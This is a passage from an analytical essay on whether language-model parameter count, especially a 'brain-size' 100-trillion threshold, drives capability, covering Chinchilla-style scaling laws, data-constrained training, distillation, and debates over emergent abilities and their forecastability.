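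E is the loss that no model can avoid, because even a perfect predictor can't know which of several reasonable words a writer will choose. The size term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from having only N parameters. The data term, B/D^β, is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The team at Google's DeepMind laboratory trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted the formula to their losses, which gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

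Because the exponents are small, returns diminish quickly. Doubling the parameters cuts the size term by 21%, and doubling the data cuts the data term by 18%. The table applies the formula to two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, and to two imaginary ones. The terms may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
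| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| Brain-size model with Gopher's data | 100 trillion | 300 billion | 0.007 | 0.251 | 1.948 |
| Small model with more data | 17.5 billion | 5.2 trillion | 0.134 | 0.113 | 1.937 |

Too little data adds about five times as much to Gopher's loss as too few parameters. A dense model at the brain-size threshold, trained on the same data as Gopher, would have a slightly higher predicted loss than Chinchilla, despite having 1,400 times as many parameters and taking about 300 times as much compute to train. Even infinitely many parameters would only lower the predicted loss to 1.941 with that amount of data.

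A model can still be too small to match Chinchilla, however much of the same kind of text it is trained on. Below about 2.9 billion parameters, the size term alone exceeds Chinchilla's size and data terms combined. Better methods can lower that minimum.

The figures for the brain-size model are a long extrapolation, because that model is about 6,000 times larger than any used to fit the formula. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on models that used more compute than those it was fitted to, and found that its errors grew as the difference in compute increased. Metaculus (2021) asked whether learning would slow substantially in a model with 10^14 parameters trained on 10^14 tokens, and in early 2025 the 29 forecasters put the chance at 30%. The formula also predicts only loss, and a model's abilities might change suddenly even if its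 loss falls smoothly.

### Kaplan's advice and Chinchilla

Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives from the formula that the best model size is proportional to compute raised to the power β/(α + β). If α and β are about equal, that power is about one half, so model size and data should grow at about the same rate and the number of tokens per parameter should hardly change.

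Two years before Chinchilla, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI had given different advice in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that larger models learn more from each token, and concluded that the best use of compute was to train very large models on a fairly modest amount of data and stop well before the loss levelled off. With ten times as much compute, they would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used only 1.8 times as much data. Developers mostly followed this approach, training GPT-3, Gopher and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on roughly 300 billion tokens each.

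If that advice had been right, models with 100 trillion parameters would have been much closer. If models had grown from GPT-3 at Kaplan's rate, a dense model of that size would have been the best use of about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, only three or four times the training compute of Grok 4. With 20 tokens per parameter, the same model needs about 2,400 times Grok 4's compute. Kaplan's advice was still current when Cerebras and Graphcore announced machines for models of this size, which may be one reason their plans seemed reasonable.

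Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement mainly to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers normally lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their runs, whatever their length, and measured losses partway through. The learning rate was still too high then, so training on less data looked less effective than it was. Most of Kaplan's models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's. Using three methods, Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers with ten times as much compute should make the model about three times larger and train it on about three times as much data.

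To test whether a smaller model trained on more data could outperform a larger one, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, which was more than seven times its size, on nearly every test.

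This is strong evidence against ranking models by parameter count, because Chinchilla and Gopher had nearly the same design and came from the same laboratory. However, Hoffmann and colleagues could afford only one such pair at full scale, and they warned that Chinchilla's larger dataset might have contained more of the test material. The result also doesn't show that size is useless, since in the formula adding parameters always helps a little if the data stay the same and compute is unlimited.

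### Gaining ability without size

In April 2023, a month after GPT-4's release, Altman told an audience at MIT that people paid far too much attention to parameter counts. He compared this to the gigahertz race of the 1990s and 2000s, when chipmakers competed to advertise the highest clock speed. He said few people know their phone's clock speed, because they care about what the phone can do.

The comparison is good in one respect, since clock speed does not measure how much work a chip does in each cycle. But clock speeds nearly stopped rising in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot, while parameter counts have kept growing, as Altman expected. Kimi K3 has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3. Developers now also have several other ways to make a model better.

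The simplest way to match a larger model with fewer parameters is to train a small model for longer. Chinchilla's ratio minimises the loss for a given amount of training compute, but a company also pays for computation every time someone uses the model. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) explains that counting this cost favours smaller models trained on more tokens. By the formula, the imaginary 17.5-billion-parameter model would match Chinchilla's loss with about the same training compute and cost a quarter as much to run.

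Developers now use far more training tokens per parameter than that. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) collected figures for 257 base models, which have been through only the main stage of training. The median dense model with 10 to 100 billion parameters had 210 training tokens per parameter. The median was 1,040 for models with 1 to 10 billion parameters and about 6,800 for those below 1 billion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives only one or two tokens per parameter for GPT-3 and Gopher. Two models with the same parameter count can therefore differ more than a hundredfold in the amount of training data.

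The quality of the training text matters as well as the quantity. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of public datasets and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better designs and training methods by a factor of 3.7. These runs used at most 10^19 FLOP and fairly easy tests, so the factors may differ for large models. On a larger scale, the start-up Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that its model matched the loss of DeepSeek's V4 Pro on unseen code and research papers with almost 50 times less training compute.

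Design changes can also make a model more capable for its number of parameters. In a looped model, a token passes through the same layers several times, so the model does more computation without storing more parameters. Wilson (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, increased the number of loops during training. One such model with 7.4 billion parameters matched a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a collection of benchmarks, using about a twentieth of the compute.

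The *Kimi K2* paper of 2025 compares mixture-of-experts models that have the same number of active parameters but different numbers of experts. A model with 48 experts for each one in use reached the same loss as a model with eight, using 1.69 times less compute. The extra experts helped, which supports a link between total parameters and ability. But the benefit shrinks as experts are added. Going from 32 to 48 reduced compute by a factor of only 1.15, so the total number of parameters can grow much faster than ability.

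DeepSeek's January 2025 reports on its R1 models show the effect of three other methods. The experiments used problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. In the first method, reinforcement learning, DeepSeek took a base model with 671 billion parameters, gave it problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for getting them right. This produced R1-Zero, changing the values of the parameters but not their number. The average score on the 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

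R1-Zero's score rose further, to 86.7%, without more training when the researchers had it try each problem 64 times and took its most common answer. A model can also use extra computation on one long answer by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back. R1-Zero's answers grew longer during reinforcement learning, so some of the gain in its average score also came from computation done while answering. Vegesna and Dahal (2026), in *Computational depth is all you need*, estimate that leading laboratories have increased this kind of reasoning 10,000-fold since GPT-3.

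The third method, distillation, trains one model on another's outputs. DeepSeek used answers from the full R1 to train smaller models from the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, not far below R1's 79.8%, although R1 has 21 times as many parameters in total. Reinforcement learning alone had brought a model of the same size to only 47.0%. Total parameter counts somewhat exaggerate the smaller model's efficiency, because R1 is a mixture-of-experts model that activates only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so the two models do similar amounts of computation.

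The distilled models also show that size still matters. All four learned from the same teacher, and they scored 28.9% with 1.5 billion parameters, 55.5% with 7 billion, 69.7% with 14 billion and 72.6% with 32 billion. Going from 14 billion to 32 billion added only about three points. Distillation also needs a capable teacher, which may have to be large, so part of a small model's ability can come from a larger model that is no longer running.

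### The new case for size

Most of these methods rely on plenty of text or on problems with checkable answers. Compute is growing faster than the supply of good text, so developers may increasingly have to train on the same text several times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted a law to 182 training runs with up to 500 epochs, or passes through the dataset. It found that extra parameters lose their value faster than extra epochs do, so a developer with limited data should use more of any additional compute to repeat the data than to add parameters.

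In October 2026 Ethan Baron and colleagues reached a conclusion much more favourable to large models, which their group, Q Labs, summarised the following month. According to *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026), the best model size for a fixed dataset keeps growing as compute grows. For a dataset of 5 trillion tokens and 10^29 FLOP, their law recommends about 7,000 times as many parameters as Chinchilla's ratio does. Chinchilla's ratio gives 250 billion parameters, so their law recommends about 1.75 × 10^15, more than 17 times the brain-size threshold.

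They start by comparing models with people. If each synapse counts as one parameter, a person has about 100 trillion parameters and learns language from some 200 million tokens, which is 500,000 parameters per token. Chinchilla has 20 tokens per parameter, or 0.05 parameters per token, so the human ratio is 10 million times higher. Hinton used a similar comparison to explain how machines with plenty of data can manage with fewer connections than a brain. Vegesna and colleagues suggest that machines short of data should become more like brains. However, the 200 million tokens leave out everything a person learns by seeing, touching and moving, so the real difference in data is probably much smaller.

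The Q Labs law starts from Hoffmann's formula and adds two terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)^δ (N/U^γ)^κ − F/(N^ν U^ε R^ρ) × (1 − 1/M)^μ.

Here U is the number of unique tokens in the dataset and R is the number of epochs, so the model trains on a total of UR tokens. The fourth term is a penalty for overfitting, which happens when a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. The penalty is zero when R is 1, because no data is repeated, and it grows with more repetition or with a larger model trained on the same data. The term comes from *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026).

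The last term is the gain from an ensemble, which averages the predictions of M models. Different models make partly different mistakes, and averaging cancels some of them out. With a single model, 1 − 1/M is zero, so there is no gain. It rises to one half with two models and seven eighths with eight, so each new model adds less.

The networks in an ensemble can come from separate training runs or from snapshots, which are copies of one network saved at different times during a run. *q0* (2026), which builds on a snapshot method from 2017, reports that the most heavily trained version matched the accuracy that ordinary training would have reached with about 16 times as much data.

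Much of the disagreement with earlier work is about weight decay, a setting that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero during training, which discourages memorising. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay reduced the overfitting penalty by about 70%. Baron and colleagues went further and increased weight decay along with model size and the number of epochs. If developers keep the usual weight decay, a larger model may do worse on repeated data, and they will wrongly blame its size.

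Other studies find that a fixed dataset limits how large a model can usefully be. In the law fitted by *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), the best model size levels off however much compute is available. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) finds a limit on both model size and the number of epochs, but adds that this limit depends on the training method and that strong weight decay with ensembling can keep the loss falling. Q Labs has the stronger case if its settings also work for much larger models, but nobody has shown that they do.

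### How far the extrapolation reaches

The experiments were very small compared with the recommendation. In one set of runs, Vegesna and colleagues trained models of three sizes on 50 million tokens, a hundred-thousandth of 5 trillion, to show how the best weight decay changes. Even training a billion-parameter model on those tokens 100 times over would use only 3 × 10^19 FLOP, and 10^29 is more than three billion times as much. Vegesna and colleagues also checked their settings at 16 times the compute used for the fit and came within 0.01 of the best loss, a good result that supports only a tiny part of the extrapolation.

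The figure of 7,000 also depends on which model the Q Labs ensemble is compared with. Training a model with 250 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1/13,000 of the compute that the ensemble would use. With 10^29 FLOP and unlimited text, Chinchilla's ratio gives a dense model with about 29 trillion parameters, trained on 580 trillion tokens. The ensemble would still have about 60 times as many parameters as that model, but most of the factor of 7,000 comes from fixing the data at 5 trillion tokens, less than some developers already use.

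Most importantly for the brain-size threshold, the 1.75 × 10^15 parameters are a sum over all members of the ensemble. A budget of 10^29 FLOP limits how large the separately trained networks can be. Dividing it by 6 and by 5 trillion tokens gives

parameters × epochs ≈ 3.3 × 10^15,

where the parameters are the total for all separate runs. If every one of the 1.75 × 10^15 parameters belonged to a separately trained network, there would be enough compute for fewer than two epochs. Vegesna and colleagues say that the models train for several epochs each, so the sum probably includes several snapshots of the same network. With ten epochs, the separately trained networks would have 330 trillion parameters between them. If there were eight such networks, each would have about 40 trillion, less than half the brain-size threshold.

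Snapshots of a model, unlike identical copies, differ from one another, and averaging them improves predictions. But an ensemble is different from one giant network, and there is some evidence that dividing up the parameters helps. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), ensembles of four models had a loss about 0.15 lower than single models with the same total number of parameters.

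Later work at Q Labs also shows that learning more from limited data doesn't always require more parameters. Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining*, combined snapshots with looping and applied the method to molecules, DNA and crystals. One training run matched models trained on up to 56 times as much data for molecules and 24 times as much for DNA and crystals. The crystal model had 113 million parameters but did about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 300 million.

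Running the full ensemble would also take a lot of computation, about 3.5 × 10^15 operations per token, so an exascale machine would produce fewer than 300 tokens a second. A company would probably train a smaller model on the ensemble's predictions and offer that instead. In that case, a very large number of parameters might be useful for learning a skill but unnecessary for performing it afterwards.

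In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the writer Gwern Branwen (2024) proposes training extremely large networks on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets, with a very high learning rate and strong measures against memorising. Such a network would do badly for most of its training and then "catapult" to generalising as people do. It would remember little of its training text but would be much harder to fool. Gwern suggests that today's models and human brains make opposite trade-offs, which would explain why models know so much and still make strange mistakes.

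The proposal would make size important again, because it requires far more parameters than the data seem to justify. Gwern thinks researchers could test it with a model of several trillion parameters and relatively few training steps. No such test has confirmed it, and Gwern rates the idea "unlikely" to be right but gives it the highest score for importance. Gwern and Q Labs both give reasons to build larger networks when data are scarce, but no reason to expect anything special at 100 trillion parameters. In the Q Labs law, the recommended number rises smoothly past that point.

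### Facts and skills

Gwern's imagined network would have an enormous number of parameters but know few facts, whereas in today's models, factual knowledge is the ability most closely tied to size. In TMTPost's August 2026 article *从数参数到算算力*, the Chinese AI researcher Tang Jie describes parameters as a warehouse for knowledge and says the number of operations is what really determines intelligence.

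There is good evidence that knowledge follows parameter count, such as Li's finding that total parameters predict recall better than active ones do. But parameter count only sets a limit, and how much a model learns within it depends on training. Without looking anything up, Chinchilla answered 35.5% of a set of factual questions correctly and Gopher 28.2%, although Gopher had four times as many parameters. Many of the facts probably did not appear often enough in Gopher's training data for it to store them.

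The part about intelligence is less secure. R1-Zero's score more than quadrupled with a fixed number of parameters, so a model's size does not determine how well it reasons, but the larger distilled models did reason better than the smaller ones. Skill and knowledge also overlap, because a mathematical problem is easier to solve for someone who remembers a useful theorem. A better summary is that size limits recall more directly than reasoning, and that developers have found more ways around the limit on reasoning.

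Reasoning and research skill matter more for the singularity than recall. An AI researcher can look up the year a museum opened, but it has to work out for itself which experiment to run next. If a parameter count mainly shows how many facts a model could hold, the feedback loop in AI research depends only partly on what the count measures.

### An experiment to settle it

Existing comparisons don't separate the effect of size from the effects of data, training methods and computation at the time of use. A better test would use one dataset of about 100 billion tokens, which is enough for 5 billion parameters at Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers would train single networks of five sizes, from 5 billion to 500 billion parameters, at several compute budgets, tuning the weight decay for each. They would also train ensembles of smaller networks with the same total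 parameters and compute.

The researchers would then give every model the same reinforcement learning and the same amount of computation per answer. They would test recall with obscure facts from the dataset, and reasoning with new problems that include the facts needed to solve them. Finally, they would train a 5-billion-parameter model on the outputs of the best system.

Training the largest network for ten epochs would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP. With five trials at each size and the same amount of compute again for the ensembles, the largest budget would be about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, not counting reinforcement learning. That is less than a tenth of Grok 4's training compute, so a large company could do it.

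If the best single network got larger with every increase in compute, and the largest networks were clearly better at new problems, size would deserve more attention than it has had since Chinchilla. If ensembles of smaller networks did just as well, the total number of parameters would matter but the size of any one network would not. If the 5-billion-parameter student kept most of the skill, outsiders could learn little about a model's ability from its parameter count, even if the student's teacher had needed to be large.

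## Whether new abilities arrive suddenly as models grow

An ability such as adding numbers or writing a working program might appear suddenly as a model grows, even if the model's loss falls smoothly. This matters most if the singularity means the point at which prediction fails, because anyone proposing a size threshold would then need evidence that growth brings unexpected abilities.

### The case for surprises

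GPT-3 surprised many people in 2020. It had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and could pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's instructions, although OpenAI had only trained it to predict text. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern took this as evidence that large enough networks, trained on enough varied data, develop increasingly sophisticated behaviour without any special design.

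Gwern argues that a network can predict text in many ways, and that training tends to find the simplest one that works. Memorising is the simplest way to predict a few sums. But no network could memorise all the sums on the internet, so with enough data and parameters, learning to add becomes simpler. The switch could be abrupt, yet it might barely change the loss. For example, Gwern estimates that learning which pronoun goes with which name improves the average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character.

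Gwern could extrapolate the loss, which would fall from about 1.73 to 1.24 with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute. But Gwern did not know what a model with that loss could do, and knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively when GPT-3's new skills would appear. The LessWrong essay *larger language models may disappoint you* made the less dramatic claim that enlarging a model mostly makes the abilities of small models more reliable.

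*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes how smooth and abrupt changes can coexist. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The model with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%, although loss fell smoothly over the same range. The paper compares performance on a single task to the weather on a single day, which is harder to predict than a season's average.

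Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, GPT-3 became able to add and subtract three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters. Another example is Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even with 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI's researchers suspected that its design was the reason. But Google's PaLM, which had a broadly similar design, beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

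The Word in Context benchmark is a good example for people who think size matters, because experts had blamed GPT-3's failure on something other than size, and a larger model, PaLM, was enough to overcome it. However, PaLM also used about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of parameter count.

### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is L tokens long, a model gets each token right with probability p, and a mistake in one token doesn't affect the others. If the test gives a point only for a completely correct answer, then

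chance of full marks = p^L.

The table applies this to answers of ten tokens.

| Per-token accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of full marks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Between the rows for 0.80 and 0.95, per-token accuracy rises by less than a fifth, while the chance of a completely correct answer rises more than fivefold. Counting wrong tokens instead would show only steady improvement. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 gets about one answer in 1,000 completely right, so it has roughly a 91% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test and appearing to have no ability.

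Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by asking GPT-3 models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. The share of completely correct answers jumped as the models grew, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell smoothly. When the researchers added more questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, more than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had reported appeared under just two scoring methods. One requires an exact match, and the other gives a point only if the model ranks the right option first.

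Researchers have created apparent jumps in ability on purpose by changing how they score a test. Image-recognition networks improved steadily with size, but they seemed to gain an ability suddenly when they earned a point only for classifying several images in a row correctly.

The same arithmetic makes the jump in GPT-3's addition scores smaller. If each answer has three digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. The score rises eightyfold, while per-digit accuracy rises about fourfold. But per-digit accuracy still doubles between about 6 billion and 13 billion parameters, so the scoring method may not explain the whole jump. The calculation is rough because one missed carry can make several digits wrong at once.

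### What smoother scoring leaves unexplained

Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they question only some of the reported cases of emergent abilities, and that models may still have such abilities. There are two good answers to their argument.

Users care about the whole answer, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run at all. Suppose a research task takes 100 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it. If the reliability of each step rises from 99% to 99.9%, the chance of finishing the task rises from 37% to 90%. An AI company would notice that difference even if the reliability of each step had improved smoothly.

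But a sharp change can still be predictable. Someone who had tracked the reliability of single steps could have forecast the rise to 90%. The argument about whole answers therefore shows that smooth progress can have sudden consequences, but if the singularity is supposed to be unpredictable, a defender also needs to show that those consequences could not have been forecast.

Some jumps remain even with smoother scoring. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time, which all-or-nothing scoring can't explain. However, these models were small, so the result doesn't support the idea that sudden change requires great size.

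### Thresholds in loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give better evidence of a real jump. They trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight of twelve tests, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, made up of exam questions and math word problems, the models began to do better than guessing only once their loss fell to about 2.2.

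The threshold was about the same for models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters. Models with the same loss also performed about equally well, whatever their size.

Du and colleagues then rescored the exam questions with continuous measures, including the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities that a model gives to the options. Lower scores are better. With four options, a model that gives 100% to one option at random scores 1.5 on average, while a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The Brier score can therefore improve smoothly from 1.5 to 0.75 while the model is still only guessing. The models did better than 0.75 only after their loss had fallen below the threshold. This is a strong argument against the claim that continuous scoring makes jumps disappear, at least for these tests.

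Many combinations of size and data can produce the same loss. In the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, a dense model with 1.5 billion parameters needs about 660 billion tokens to reach a loss of 2.2, one with 32 billion parameters needs 56 billion tokens, and one with 100 trillion parameters needs 25 billion tokens. On these figures, even a dense model of brain size would be above the 2.2 threshold after one pass through BaGuaLu's 17.5 billion tokens. The exact numbers are only illustrative, because losses on different collections of text aren't comparable.

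Wei and colleagues say that no ability is tied to a fixed scale, and the examples they list support this. Scores on the MMLU exam questions rose well above chance at 175 billion parameters in GPT-3, at 280 billion in Gopher and at 70 billion in Chinchilla, which was trained on far more data. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3, almost three times as large, did not. Researchers first found that training a model to follow instructions helped only above about 68 billion parameters, but others soon got similar results with 11 billion.

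If every model trains on the same data in the same way, an ability that appears below a certain loss can also seem to appear above a certain size. That size changes when developers vary the data.

Loss also has limits as a marker. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that later stages of training can greatly change a model's performance without changing the compute used for the main stage. For example, the mathematics scores of DeepSeek's R1-Zero rose through reinforcement learning. Du and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts models, and they warn that there may be no further thresholds at lower losses.

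### How well researchers can forecast abilities

Many forecasts from smaller models fail, as we would expect if abilities were truly unpredictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved predictably on only 18 (39%) as the loss fell. On the rest, scores jumped, got worse, rose and fell, varied erratically or showed no trend.

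Some of this irregularity comes from how researchers run their tests. CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, produced a curve that rose and fell in one study and a clean trend in another that used a different number of answer choices. On another task, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. So the 39% figure describes that collection of experiments and is not a fixed limit on prediction.

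Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got much better results. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted a simple law to each of twelve benchmarks:

−log(score) = A/C^α.

Here C is the training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, they adjusted the score so that guessing scores zero. The law predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as those it was fitted to, with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems.

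However, Krajewski and colleagues left out of the fit any run that scored less than five points above guessing, because such low scores are noisy. This removed the flat stretch that comes before a jump. Their result is good evidence that researchers can forecast how an ability grows once it is visible, but little evidence that they can forecast when it will first appear.

Forecasts also get worse the further they extrapolate in compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that forecasts of success rates were useful only if they drew on models within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute. OpenAI had done somewhat better with GPT-4. As Krajewski and colleagues recount, the company forecast its average performance on a coding test from models with a thousandth of the compute, but also noted that larger models could do worse on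 individual problems before the average showed anything unusual.

Forecasts of a model's performance can be more accurate when they use a measure close to the task. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) followed a model with 7 billion parameters through training and used the first 80,000 steps to predict its scores at 1.4 million steps. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the forecast from a measure designed for the task was off by 0.3 percentage points, compared with 9.4 for the forecast from loss and 10.5 for the one from compute. But the tailored measure was the most accurate on only two of the four tasks, and because the model's size never changed, the study doesn't show whether the method can use small models to predict the scores of larger ones.

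In October 2026, Lourie, Cho and colleagues found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small models can also mislead forecasters because they are very sensitive to their training settings, such as the learning rate. With 4 or 16 trials of different settings at each size, the researchers saw no scaling law in models of 4 million to 34 million parameters. With 256 trials, they saw a clear law that accurately predicted the loss of larger models. They are more cautious about abilities. They accept that models with the same loss and the same data have the same abilities, but add that these may be hard to predict.

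Nobody can now confidently forecast the abilities of a fully trained dense model at the brain-size threshold, mainly because it would need over 1,000 times as much training compute as Grok 4. But developers would reach that size gradually. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a hundredfold increase would take almost three years, so forecasters would have models closer in scale to work from by the time anyone built it.

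### The jump at Mythos

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests of hacking skill into one index. On this index, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

All-or-nothing scoring probably doesn't explain the jump, because much of it came from tests that give partial credit. For example, one test counts how many of 16 capabilities a model gains inside a web browser's JavaScript engine, and simulated attacks are scored by the number of steps completed.

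The gain was uneven, though. Mythos Preview was clearly better at exploiting known weaknesses in software, but Epoch AI could not tell how much better it was at finding them. In May, 21 organisations together recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 average, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to firms that searched their own software, so the rise may partly reflect more searching. In curl, a program that other AI tools had already checked, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a step up in a field that was already improving quickly.

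In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz attributes the model's gains to its size. He argues that Mythos does not break the trend after accounting for its larger size and the time since earlier models, but that the renewed ability to build larger models is effectively a break in itself. Todd had also pointed to size, but without Anthropic's figures, neither can show how much of the gain came from extra parameters.

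Epoch AI provides evidence that a model's abilities don't depend only on its size. An early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, while the version that Anthropic released in April was much better. Checkpoints of one model normally have the same number of parameters, so the difference probably came from further training. A larger network may still have made that training more effective.

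A model can also be ahead of the trend over time without its abilities having jumped at a certain size. If the compute used for leading models typically grows fivefold a year, a model with about 2.6 times the compute expected for its date is seven months early, even if ability rises smoothly with compute. Mythos Preview shows that a company can surprise people by building a more capable model sooner than they expected, but not that any particular parameter count produced the surprise.

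### One surprise and many

Overall progress can be predictable even when nobody can predict at what size models will become able to do a given task. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, each of which models suddenly become able to do at some particular size. If those sizes are spread at random over a 10,000-fold range, with equal numbers expected in each tenfold step, then every tenfold increase in size adds about 250 tasks, usually give or take 14 or so. A forecaster could therefore predict roughly how many tasks the next increase would add without knowing which ones. Ganguli and colleagues make this point with their comparison to the weather.

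The average score across tasks stops being predictable if scores on many tasks jump at the same time. This can happen on a small scale, since Du and colleagues found four tasks with the same threshold. But their experiments showed nothing like a general jump in ability, because scores on those four tasks climbed gradually after the threshold and the other eight tasks had been improving all along.

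A single sudden gain in ability could still be enough if the task were important enough, and AI research is the obvious candidate. But research combines many skills, and OpenAI's agents are much better at some of them than at others. The ability to do all of AI research is therefore less likely to appear at one model size, although models could lack one last essential skill and then gain it abruptly.

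Overall progress can also upset a long-range forecast when it is smooth, if its rate differs from what the forecaster expected. Cotra's forecast went wrong mainly because algorithms improved faster than she expected, and knowing the size of today's largest model would not have corrected that error.

### Testing for a threshold

Researchers could separate the effects of size and loss by training models of several sizes on the same text and saving many checkpoints, so that they can compare different sizes at the same loss. They would then give every checkpoint the same further training and test it on both complete answers and smaller steps. Finding that an ability appears at the same parameter count across widely different losses would support a size threshold, while finding that it appears at the same loss across widely different sizes, as in Du and colleagues' experiments, would count against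 one.

The tests would also need to rule out measurement artifacts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump persists when researchers change the scoring method, the prompt or the subset of questions, and whether they can find a mechanism inside the model that explains it. A jump that appears under only one of 40 scoring methods is weak evidence that an ability arrived suddenly.

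Developers could test whether progress as a whole becomes less predictable as models grow by publishing forecasts before each large training run. Suppose a company gave a 90% interval for each of 100 varied tasks. About ten results should fall outside their intervals by chance. If 30 or 40 did, and the number kept rising as models grew, prediction would be failing in the way that Vinge's idea of a singularity requires. To support the brain-size threshold in particular, forecasts would have to be reliable just below 100 trillion parameters and fail much more often near that size.
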